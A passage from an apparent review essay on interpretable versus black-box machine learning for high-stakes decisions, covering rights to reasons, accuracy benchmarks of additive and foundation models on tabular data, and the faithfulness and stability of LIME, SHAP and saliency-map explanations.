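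London goes further and recommends prospective trials that compare a system with standard care and measure what happens to patients. Such a trial would also show whether doctors ignore or misread the system's output, in which case its accuracy on stored images would do patients little good. London also wants hospitals to keep checking accuracy after the trial. This matters more for classifiers than for drugs, because a classifier's inputs can change whenever a hospital buys a new scanner, while a drug such as aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital.

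Together, these tests would largely answer the objection that held-out data can share the training data's flaws. They wouldn't necessarily identify the shortcut, and somebody still has to decide which hospitals, scanners or patients to compare. Explanations can help with that decision by suggesting what might be wrong, though only a test can confirm it. For example, an explanation revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers, a fault that a held-out test missed.

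### Reasons that an accuracy figure doesn't give

People affected by a decision may want to know why it went against them, and they can't learn that from any test result. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses decisions to withdraw treatment that doctors consider futile. Disputes often arise because it is unclear whether the main reason is that the treatment has no prospect of working or that the hospital is rationing it. Suppose a classifier recommends withdrawing treatment and has an excellent record of predicting which patients will die. Its record would help persuade a family that the prognosis was right, but they still wouldn't know whether rationing had influenced the recommendation.

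*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* makes a more general version of this objection to London. It argues that medicine involves relations between people as well as cures, and that an opaque system leaves patients without answers to key questions about their treatment. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* warns that deciding whether to use a system on accuracy alone merely transfers the old paternalism of doctors to machines. It proposes letting patients choose whether AI is used in their care.

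Many people would give up an explanation for better medical care, but fewer would in court. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries in England, totalling 36 people. Over five days, jurors heard from experts and chose between three systems in each of four scenarios. The first system was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions, the second was as accurate as the expert and partly explained them, and the third was more accurate than the expert but explained almost nothing.

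| Scenario | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | Almost no explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Kidney transplant | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

Jurors who favoured explanations said these help people improve their prospects and make bias easier to find. This may be why the votes differed between scenarios: a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to prepare for the next application, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment. The organisers chose the accuracy levels to make the trade-off clear, so the votes don't show that real systems require people to choose between accuracy and explanation.

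*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants valued interpretability most when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, but in those same conditions they put accuracy first if they couldn't have both. The stakes are also high in criminal justice, but the jurors' votes on it don't fit this pattern.

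However, opinion polls can't settle whether a person is entitled to reasons for a decision. EU law gives people some rights to reasons regardless of how accurate the system is, and a defendant's claim to reasons doesn't depend on whether most patients would give up theirs.

More testing can't meet this claim, because a test measures how a classifier performs over many cases. Good results give a parole board a good reason to use the classifier, but that reason is the same for every prisoner. A prisoner who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know what counted against him, so that he can argue that it is false, irrelevant or unfair. If the classifier is right about 95 prisoners in 100, the other five have grounds for complaint, but the accuracy rate doesn't identify them. Raising accuracy to 99 per cent would reduce the five to one, but wouldn't help that prisoner make his case.

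Explanations don't automatically meet the claim either. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) argues that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. A short rule list at least shows the exact grounds for a decision, so a 19-year-old man flagged by the three-rule model of reoffending can object to being judged on his age and sex.

A professional can sometimes supply the reasons that a black box doesn't give. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that a doctor may use a black box's diagnosis if the doctor can then confirm it independently, just as a writer can judge a spelling checker's correction. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of arguments on both sides, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against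 all medical AI that lacks explanations. If a network flags a possible tumour, a biopsy can confirm it and the doctor can show the patient the result, but a parole board has no such test for whether a prisoner will be arrested again.

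## Do interpretable models lose accuracy?

Whether a black box is more accurate than an interpretable model depends mainly on the data, although Hinton assumes it is in his question about the surgeon. On tables of meaningful features, the best additive models come within about a percentage point of boosted trees, which were the usual black boxes for such data until recently. New neural networks for tables have widened the gap. On photographs and text, models that people can read in full are much less accurate than black boxes.

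### Where the belief in a trade-off came from

Leo Breiman wrote in his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* that simple, interpretable functions don't make the most accurate predictors. But when he compared single decision trees, which are easy to read, with random forests, the difference in accuracy varied greatly between data sets. The forest cut the error rate from about 12 per cent to 3 per cent on measurements of printed letters, but only from about 25 per cent to 24 per cent on medical data about diabetes.

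In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, illustrated the belief that interpretable models are less accurate with a chart in its call for proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The chart placed neural networks at the accurate but unexplainable end and decision trees at the other.

Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes have no scale. It is also unclear which algorithms it compares. A 1984 tree algorithm would be less accurate than a 2018 neural network, but that would be little evidence of how well the best interpretable models of 2018 perform. Anyone can also produce a trade-off by removing parts of a good model until it gets worse.

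These are good reasons to ignore the chart, but they don't show that there is no trade-off. Rudin herself claims that it isn't inevitable. She writes that when the features are meaningful and the data is properly prepared, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or rule lists.

Rudin's example from credit scoring is a 2018 contest run by the company FICO. The organisers, who had not expected an interpretable model to be possible, told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her collaborators submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the contest's data, but this is only one data set.

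### Early comparisons

In 1993 the computer scientist Robert Holte tested rules that use only one feature. On most of his 16 data sets, they were only a few percentage points less accurate than decision trees built by a leading algorithm. This shows that a single feature can contain much of the predictable pattern in a data set. Because both kinds of model are readable, the result does not directly compare interpretable models with black boxes.

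In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand compared how much a simple linear method and the best published method each improved on the error rate of always guessing the most common class. The linear method often achieved more than 90 per cent of the best method's improvement, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), which cites the result in recommending that developers consider simple models.

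Hand's measure can make a simple model look better than it is. Suppose guessing is wrong 50 per cent of the time, the best method 5 per cent and the linear method 9.5 per cent. The linear method achieves 90 per cent of the best method's improvement over guessing (40.5 points out of 45) but makes nearly twice as many mistakes. Hand argues more convincingly that small advantages on test data may disappear in use, because the population changes after training and some recorded labels are wrong.

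In medicine, the main evidence is a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, which covers 282 comparisons from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. In the other 137, machine learning performed better on average, by about the difference between an AUC of 0.75 and one of 0.81. Flawed comparisons therefore probably account for much of machine learning's apparent advantage.

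The review is limited as evidence for Rudin's argument. The typical study had only about 1,250 patients and 19 predictors, and with so little data a complex model has little chance to find complex patterns. The review also counted single decision trees as machine learning, so its averages don't compare logistic regression only with black boxes.

### Additive models against boosted trees

Logistic regression is no longer the best interpretable model for tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used models on 20 tabular data sets. After tuning every model, which took 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. An earlier study by members of the same group reached the same conclusion with five additive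 models and six conventional ones, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

"No strict trade-off" is a weaker claim than "no loss". The first would be true if additive models were as accurate as the black boxes on some data sets and slightly less accurate on the rest, so the size of the gap matters.

*Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2024) compares additive models with black boxes at predicting deaths and length of stay from a public collection of patient records. The additive models' AUC was 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points lower, and the gap stayed about as small when they used only 2.2 per cent of the features. With a gap of 0.9 points, the black box would rank about nine more pairs of patients correctly in every 1,000.

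*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) is about a different method, but it includes a much larger comparison of existing classifiers, run as baselines on four collections of data sets. The many baselines include the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), CatBoost (a boosted-tree program) and TabICLv2 (a new kind of neural network).

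| Collection | Data sets | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Average over all 386 | | 76.0% | 81.0% | 82.1% | 84.5% |

The EBM is 1.1 points behind CatBoost on average. XGBoost, also a boosted-tree program, averages 81.5 per cent, only half a point ahead of the EBM. Most of the EBM's shortfall against CatBoost comes from TALENT, and the two models are nearly level in two of the other collections. This supports Rudin's view of additive models. There is less support for her claim about logistic regression, which trails CatBoost by six points, although her claim concerns data prepared more carefully than these sets were.

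Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training cases per data set. Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis of estimation error implies that small samples favour simpler models, so the accuracy gap could be wider for a bank with a million customers.

The gap is also wider when models predict a quantity instead of a class. On 119 such data sets, the EBM's typical error was 0.60 of the quantity's standard deviation, compared with 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.48 for TabICLv2.

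The largest benchmark of interpretable models can't show whether they lose accuracy, because it includes no black-box models for comparison. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, 79 of which are classification tasks. On those 79, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) was slightly ahead, and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats features as independent, was clearly behind. The other five classifiers, which included logistic regression and small decision trees, had no consistent ranking. A developer therefore can't know in advance which interpretable classifier will do best and has to try several.

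The benchmark does show a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity among interpretable models that predict quantities. Adding squares and products of the features to a linear model made it more accurate but gave it many more terms to read. For decision trees, the optimal-tree algorithm GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the standard algorithm with only slightly lower accuracy, but it took about 100 times as long.

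### Studies that found a loss

Some studies report that interpretable models are less accurate. In *Trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for predictive in silico modeling*, Johansson and colleagues (2011) compared interpretable and opaque models on 16 classification tasks from drug research. The opaque models were generally more accurate, though the difference was often small.

Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, scored traffic prediction models for interpretability and found a significant negative correlation between that score and predictive performance. Such a correlation depends on the scoring method, and researchers disagree on how to score interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* notes that the criteria of Kruschel and colleagues ranked decision trees low for interpretability, although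 most people would put them near the top.

Readable models lose the most accuracy when they are a poor match for the data. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested two traditional readable models and several black boxes on seven data sets. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare classes as much weight as common ones.

| Data set | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
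|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Forest type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Hand gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

On the first five data sets, the better of the two readable models is within 0.05 of XGBoost. A developer who tried only logistic regression on the car ratings would have seen a very large gap, which a decision tree nearly closes. Both readable models are well behind on forest type, and neither comes close on hand gestures. The gesture features are measurements of moving hands, which are closer to raw sensor readings than a person's age or debts are. This fits Rudin's distinction between meaningful features and raw data. However, the comparison has no additive model, so it may overstate how much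 accuracy readable models lose.

Bell and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, questioned whether interpretable models are easier to understand. In two policy settings, education and housing, they measured how well people understood each model, for instance by asking them to anticipate its output. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but they also didn't find that the interpretable models were easier to understand. If that result holds generally, the explainability axis of DARPA's chart needs measuring as well as the accuracy axis.

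### Tabular foundation models

For years, researchers could say that no type of model dominated on tabular data. Rudin relied on this in 2018, reasoning that if very different algorithms perform similarly, an interpretable one can probably match them. Tabular foundation models have since weakened that premise.

These are neural networks that, like TabPFN, learn in advance from huge numbers of artificial tables. To use one, a hospital supplies the records and outcomes of past patients, along with the record of a new patient. The network processes them all at once and uses the past patients to predict the new patient's outcome, without further training on the hospital's data.

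Including this kind of network in the comparison by Eisenberg and colleagues raises the EBM's average shortfall from 1.1 points to 3.5. The cap of 1,600 training cases may overstate the networks' advantage, since they do especially well on small and medium-sized data sets, but they also lead on larger ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) used 55 data sets, some with tens of thousands of training cases. TabICL was right 83.33 per cent of the time and CatBoost 81.47 per cent.

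Their own method, KernelICL, is an attempt to make such a network readable without losing its accuracy. It replaces the last part of TabICL with a weighted average of known outcomes:

ŷ(x) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if past case i had the outcome and 0 if not, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and third had the disease. The new patient's predicted probability is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A doctor can look up those three patients and see how much weight each one had.

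KernelICL's best version had an accuracy of 82.88 per cent, within 0.2 points of the 83.05 per cent for a single run of TabICL. TabICL's best result, 83.33 per cent, came from averaging many runs and is about half a point higher than KernelICL's.

This result shows that the final step of a foundation model can be a simple weighted average with almost no loss of accuracy. It doesn't show that an interpretable model can match a foundation model, because the weights still come from the network. The network turns each patient into a list of 512 numbers with no stated meaning, and past patients with similar lists get more weight. The doctor can see which past patients influenced the prediction, but not why the network gave them similar lists.

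Much of the accuracy comes from the network. Finding neighbours by the original features instead, with a comparable number of neighbours, lowers accuracy by about five points. In a diabetes data set, Miftachov and colleagues checked what the network's neighbours had in common and found them especially alike in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors. This is reassuring, but the check is a post-hoc explanation of the network.

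Even the final average can be hard to interpret. In the version that scored 82.88 per cent, the weights were spread about as widely as if the model had averaged 29 per cent of the training cases equally. With 1,000 past patients, a reader would have to look up nearly 300. When Miftachov and colleagues limited the average to five neighbours, accuracy fell to 81.28 per cent, slightly below CatBoost's, so a model meant to remove the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability still had one.

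### Which models count as interpretable

Eisenberg and colleagues describe their method, TICL³, as interpretable by design. It first fits one linear model to a foundation model's predictions for the whole data set. For each new case, it uses the foundation model to find 400 similar training cases and fits a second linear model to the first one's errors on them. It then adds the two linear models together and uses the resulting formula to make the prediction.

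The second step resembles LIME, but in TICL³ the local linear model makes the prediction itself, so its output can't differ from that of the model it explains. TICL³ was only 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2 and beat CatBoost in 266 of the 386 comparisons.

However, each case gets its own formula, which depends heavily on the network. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction, because changing the feature may change which cases the network retrieves. On ten data sets, the first linear model alone was right 76.1 per cent of the time. Adding the case-by-case correction, which no reader can survey in advance, raised this to 89.9 per cent.

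Elhadri and colleagues' method, XNNTAB, raises a similar doubt. It trains an ordinary neural network, breaks the network's internal signals into many separate features and adds these up with fixed weights. It then looks for a rule to describe each feature, such as "unmarried, 31 or younger and with little education". XNNTAB scored at least as well as the original network on six of the seven data sets and 0.001 lower on the other.

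But XNNTAB computes its predictions from the signals, not the rules. That example rule covers only 55 per cent of the training cases that strongly activate its feature, and for some features the software finds no rule. On the forest data, a prediction uses 115 features on average. Elhadri and colleagues call the rule-finding step post-hoc and incomplete.

If these methods count as interpretable, interpretable models lose about a point of accuracy or less on tabular data. A stricter standard would require that people can follow the calculation from the original features to the result. By that standard, the EBM is the strongest candidate in these comparisons, and the loss is about 3.5 points when there are few training cases. The stricter standard seems right for a defendant or a loan applicant, who needs to know how a particular fact about them affected the result. A doctor who mainly wants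 to compare a patient with earlier ones may be satisfied with KernelICL.

### Images and text

Fully interpretable models are much less accurate than neural networks on images. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that a linear classifier misread 12 per cent of the handwritten digits in a standard test, compared with less than 1 per cent for their neural network. A linear classifier gives each pixel a fixed weight, so if someone writes a 7 slightly further to the left, the ink falls on different pixels and the weights no longer match the digit.

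Interpretable models also lose accuracy on text, because the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours. On a well-known collection of film reviews, a linear classifier that uses only word counts is right about 88 per cent of the time. XLNet, a large neural network, reached about 96 per cent by 2019. This comparison understates the loss, because the word-count classifier has thousands of weights, and Lipton would say nobody can hold that many in mind.

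Rudin and colleagues write that many techniques make image networks more interpretable without losing accuracy, even on the most challenging benchmarks. The best-known examples are prototype networks. *This Looks Like That*, the 2019 paper that introduced them, reports that they were up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they were built from, although combining several of them made up the difference.

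As in KernelICL, though, the layers that compute similarity remain a black box, so the evidence on images supports the narrower claim that a network can show which comparisons it relies on with only a small loss of accuracy. This matters for the dispute over high-stakes decisions because many medical classifiers analyze X-rays and other scans.

### Tuning and preparing the data

The measured gap in accuracy also depends on how carefully the researchers tuned each model. Rudin points out that changing an algorithm's settings can affect its accuracy more than switching to another algorithm. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, or to leave out data sets on which their method does badly.

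Developers of interpretable models have the same incentive. IGANN's developers reported that their model, an additive model built from neural networks, could outperform the EBM. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that the EBM was often better, and attributed the earlier result to a setting that prevented the EBM from using pairs of features.

Poor data preparation can hurt a simple model most. All the features in the car data are categories, such as a price that is low, medium, high or very high. If software numbers these alphabetically, "high" becomes 0, "low" 1, "medium" 2 and "very high" 3. A linear model can make little use of numbers in that order, while a decision tree can split them in several places. This may be why logistic regression scored only 0.358 on the car data.

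Rudin's larger complaint is that benchmarks use fixed data, so they miss the gains from reading a model and repairing the data, as in her project on New York's electrical grid. But the repaired data would help a black box too, so a fair test would compare both kinds of model after the repairs. Developers can also find faults through post-hoc explanations, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the newsgroup headers. We can't tell from the benchmarks described here which approach helps developers find more faults, because they all keep the data fixed.

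### When a small gap matters

A one-point gap in accuracy on a single data set may be chance. Suppose two equally accurate classifiers disagree on 40 of 400 test cases. Each disagreement is then like a coin toss, and their scores will typically differ by about 1.6 points. Averages over hundreds of data sets are much more reliable, but a particular hospital can't infer from them how the models will perform on its own patients. It has to train both kinds of model and compare them on enough cases.

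If the gap is real, its importance depends on the number of decisions and how much harm a mistake does. In a cancer screening programme with 100,000 patients a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong results. The programme might accept these errors in return for a model that its doctors can check if most are false alarms that a second test would catch, but it probably should not if most are missed cancers.

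A parole board that decides 500 cases a year would make about five more mistakes with the less accurate, interpretable model, but every prisoner could see the reasons for the decision in their case.

A one-point advantage can also be small compared with the drop in performance when conditions change. In the X-ray experiments by Zech and colleagues, one network's AUC was 0.21 lower in Indiana than at the hospitals that supplied its training data. A hospital that chose a model for an extra 0.01 of AUC could lose many times that after buying new scanners. A readable model would be the better choice if reading it helped staff notice such a weakness in time.

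## Are post-hoc explanations faithful and stable?

Keeping a black box and explaining it makes sense only if the explanations are true. LIME can find the words a simple text classifier uses. On more complex models, its explanations can change with the random samples, the kernel width or a tiny change to the input, and other methods often rank the features differently. Shapley values summarise a whole model better than LIME's weights, but they don't reliably show how the model would respond if a feature changed.

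### Testing LIME on models with known features

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models they could read, because the correct explanation of a black box isn't known. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive reviews of books and DVDs from negative ones, and limited the models to ten words per review. LIME could also list ten words. On average, it recovered more than 90 per cent of the words the model used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

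A method that removed one word at a time did much worse than LIME on the decision trees, because deleting a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. LIME deletes many words at once, so it can detect a word whose effect appears only when others are missing.

This score is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because it counts the right words that LIME found but not the wrong ones it added. If a tree used four words, a list of those four and six irrelevant ones would still score 100 per cent. The score also ignores the size and sign of the weights.

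The models also suited LIME because they worked directly with words, as LIME's explanations do, and used few enough to fit in the list. A neural network might combine hundreds of features, too many for a list of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues also drew more samples than the package's default and tuned the kernel width.

In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues ran a harder test on real black boxes, including a random forest of 1,000 trees. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy, then checked whether LIME's linear model could predict which classifications would change if those features were removed. LIME did better than three alternatives on every classifier. This test compares LIME's predictions with the black box's behavior, but only on whether the label changes.

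Results on tables are less encouraging, since LIME combined high fidelity with low faithfulness in the benchmark by Bodria and colleagues.

### Random samples

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input fit the linear model to different data. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Explaining the Explainer* that, for a linear black box, the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many queries.

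The noise is worst with a narrow kernel. On tabular data with a kernel width of 0.25, the package's formula gives a copy a weight of only 0.0003 if a single feature has moved to another bin. Very few samples then affect the fit, and the ridge penalty, which stays the same size, pulls the coefficients towards zero.

S-LIME, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang introduced in 2021, deals with the noise by adjusting the number of samples. Each time it chooses a feature, it uses a statistical test to check whether the leading candidate is really ahead of the runner-up. If the result is unclear, it queries the black box on more samples. Repeated runs then tend to choose the same features, though separating two close candidates can take many queries.

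GLIME (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) builds the kernel into the sampling. It draws mostly nearby copies and counts each one fully, whereas LIME also draws distant copies and then discounts them. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found GLIME slightly more stable than LIME but no better at matching the black boxes. Both methods still fit a linear model, which can produce the same poor fit every time.

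### Kernel width

Drawing more samples doesn't help when the kernel width is the problem. Garreau and von Luxburg give the example of a black box with ten features that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂, so the first two features have equal and opposite effects and the other eight have none. With a kernel width of 1, LIME gives x₁ and x₂ coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1, and the other eight features get about zero. With a width of 0.53, x₂ gets zero as well.

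The reason is that LIME compares the input's bin with everything outside it. For a linear black box, the formula amounts to multiplying the feature's true slope by the difference between its average value inside the bin and its average outside, with copies nearer the input counting more. Suppose the slope is 10, the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the input's value is 0.5. The input then falls in one of LIME's four bins, which runs from 0 to 0.67.

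| Kernel width | LIME's coefficient for "between 0 and 0.67" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | −1.1 |

With a wide kernel, the copies outside the bin include many low values, so being in the bin seems to raise the output. With a narrow kernel, the outside copies with the most weight lie just above 0.67, because 0.5 is closer to that edge than to 0, so being in the bin seems to lower the output. At a width of about 0.7, the two effects cancel and the feature seems to have no effect.

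This analysis assumes a linear black box, normally distributed samples and no ridge penalty. It also measures the distance between a copy and the input, whereas the package counts how many features have changed bins. The package therefore reduces a copy's weight equally for every value outside the input's bin. Without the penalty, the width would then make no difference for any black box that only adds up separate effects. The width matters when features interact, as "free" and "prize" do in the spam example.

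Most black boxes combine features. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) explained a random forest's prediction on wine data with several widths. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, and increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For linear models of text, by contrast, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* found that a larger width barely changed the explanation.

The variant OptiLIME searches for the width that best balances a close fit against stable results. This replaces an arbitrary default with a stated criterion, but takes much more computation. The reader still has to choose which comparison to make, since 1.3 and −1.1 in the example above are correct answers to different questions.

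### Altered inputs unlike any real case

LIME's sampling ignores correlations between features, so some of its queries describe people who couldn't exist. The black box wasn't trained on such people, so its predictions for them may be unreliable. Two black boxes could make the same predictions for every real person and still get different LIME explanations because their predictions for impossible people differ.

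Several variants of LIME sample more realistic cases. DLIME replaces the randomly altered copies of the input with similar real training cases, chosen by clustering, so it gives the same explanation every time. However, it needs the training data, and it has little to fit if there are few similar cases. CALIME infers from reference data which features cause which others, then generates altered copies that preserve those relationships.

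Khadka and colleagues found that CALIME, which uses more realistic copies of the input than LIME, produced linear models that matched the black boxes better on average, but its explanations were much less stable. CALIME also took about 50 to 65 seconds per explanation, compared with about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

### Similar inputs, different explanations

Explanations can also differ sharply between two nearly identical people, and LIME's bins can cause this even without random noise. Suppose predicted risk falls by exactly 0.01 with each year of age, and the average ages in LIME's four bins are 24, 33, 46 and 62. A 39-year-old belongs to the second bin, whose average is 11 years below the average of the other three, so LIME assigns this age range a 0.11 increase in risk. A 40-year-old belongs to the third bin, to which LIME assigns a 0.06 decrease. The effect attributed to age changes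 sign, although the two people's predicted risks differ by only 0.01.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this kind of instability with the ratio

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where E(x) is the list of weights that explains input x. They searched for the nearby input x′ that made the ratio largest. LIME and SHAP were generally less stable by this measure than methods based on gradients.

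A large ratio doesn't always mean the explanation method is at fault. If the black box treats two similar people very differently, faithful explanations should differ too. Someone who blames the method therefore has to check that the black box changes smoothly between the two inputs, as it does in the age example.

The choice of measure also affects how stable LIME appears. Khadka and colleagues added slight noise to each input and compared the five most important features before and after. They divided the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one, so two lists that share three features score 3/7, or 0.43. LIME averaged 0.88 but scored 0.31 for one neural network trained on forest data.

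Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measured the angle between the full lists of weights from repeated runs, and LIME scored at least 0.98 on all eight of their data sets. One large, steady weight can keep that score high while the smaller weights change order. The score can therefore miss changes that a refused applicant would notice, such as two different reasons in a list of five.

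### The strongest recent variants

Recent variants mainly try to make the surrogate match the black box more closely. ABLE, by Khadka and colleagues, focuses on the boundary where the black box's classification changes. It starts from points near the input, finds a small change that reverses each point's classification, then finds another that reverses it back. The resulting pairs lie close to the boundary on opposite sides, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to them. Khadka and colleagues compare ABLE with other methods on six data sets and three kinds of neural network.

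| Method | Fidelity (R²) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| ABLE, version with the highest fidelity | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE, version that needs only queries | 0.831 | 0.901 |

ABLE's advantage is large, but Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood was small, and a straight line fits a small region more easily. Three of ABLE's four versions need the network's gradients, so only the version in the last row of the table works on any black box. For an input far from the boundary, ABLE describes where the decision would change. This helps someone who wants a different decision, but it may not show what mattered most at the input itself.

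NDT-LIME, a variant by Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, replaces LIME's linear model with a decision tree that has gradual splits instead of sharp ones. It matched a neural network more closely than LIME did on seven of eight data sets. R² rose from 0.297 to 0.960 on California house prices but fell from 0.865 to 0.713 on house prices in Ames, Iowa. Repeated runs of NDT-LIME agreed less than LIME's on all eight data sets, with the largest drop on handwritten digits, from 0.980 to 0.816.

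Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation may increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That doesn't help a reader who sees only one explanation and can't tell how faithful it is. They also compared each case's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours. The explanations were more similar than LIME's on four data sets and less similar on four.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, introduced HF-LIME, which changes both LIME's sampling and its surrogate. It draws samples directly from a ball around the input and fits a line that can bend at several points. Across five data sets, its typical error was 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but keeps the straight line, had an error 47 per cent lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement came from sampling closer to the input.

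At its default width, LIME did very badly in some of these tests. When it explained a simple probability model of wines, its typical error was 0.652, whereas always guessing a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. But the test points came from the kind of neighbourhood that HF-LIME and LEMON sample, which favoured those two methods.

A better surrogate doesn't automatically give the reader a better explanation. HF-LIME sums the terms for each feature, so the reader again sees one number per feature and can't see the curvature that improved the fit.

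### When methods disagree

A user who distrusts one method and tries another often gets a different answer. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six feature-attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP. Sarpong and Commey report that, across four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means both methods rank the features in the same order. With five features, moving the most important one to fourth place lowers the correlation to 0.4.

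Krishna and colleagues also interviewed data scientists, who often encountered such disagreements and had no principled way to settle them. Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. In the spam example, LIME's 0.5 for "free" and the Shapley value of 0.45 are each correct by their own definition. But a bank that tells an applicant "your main problem was your debt" has chosen one of those measures without saying so. A model's owner can also deliberately make such explanations misleading.

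*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and savings are almost interchangeable in the data. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies more on savings. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and savings first for the other, so it can't stay the same for both.

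The way to avoid the problem is to give up completeness and report a tie. The proof concerns rankings that should hold across equally good models, so it doesn't rule out a faithful explanation of any single model. The proof also applies to readable models.

### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. This gradually destroyed what each network had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely.

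Plain gradient maps changed when the network's upper layers were made random, but guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp outlines, gave nearly the same picture. Its maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise them. Some methods again produced maps similar to those for a properly trained network.

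The outline of a lung in such a map may therefore come from the X-ray rather than from what the network learned. Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### What Shapley values can't reveal

People often use Shapley values to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a clinical-trials study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival, and they prove that this inference is unsafe.

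Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A complete method gives contributions that add up to the model's output minus its average output over some baseline data. A linear method satisfies a separate condition: if the model adds up a separate function for each feature, each feature's contribution is the one it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

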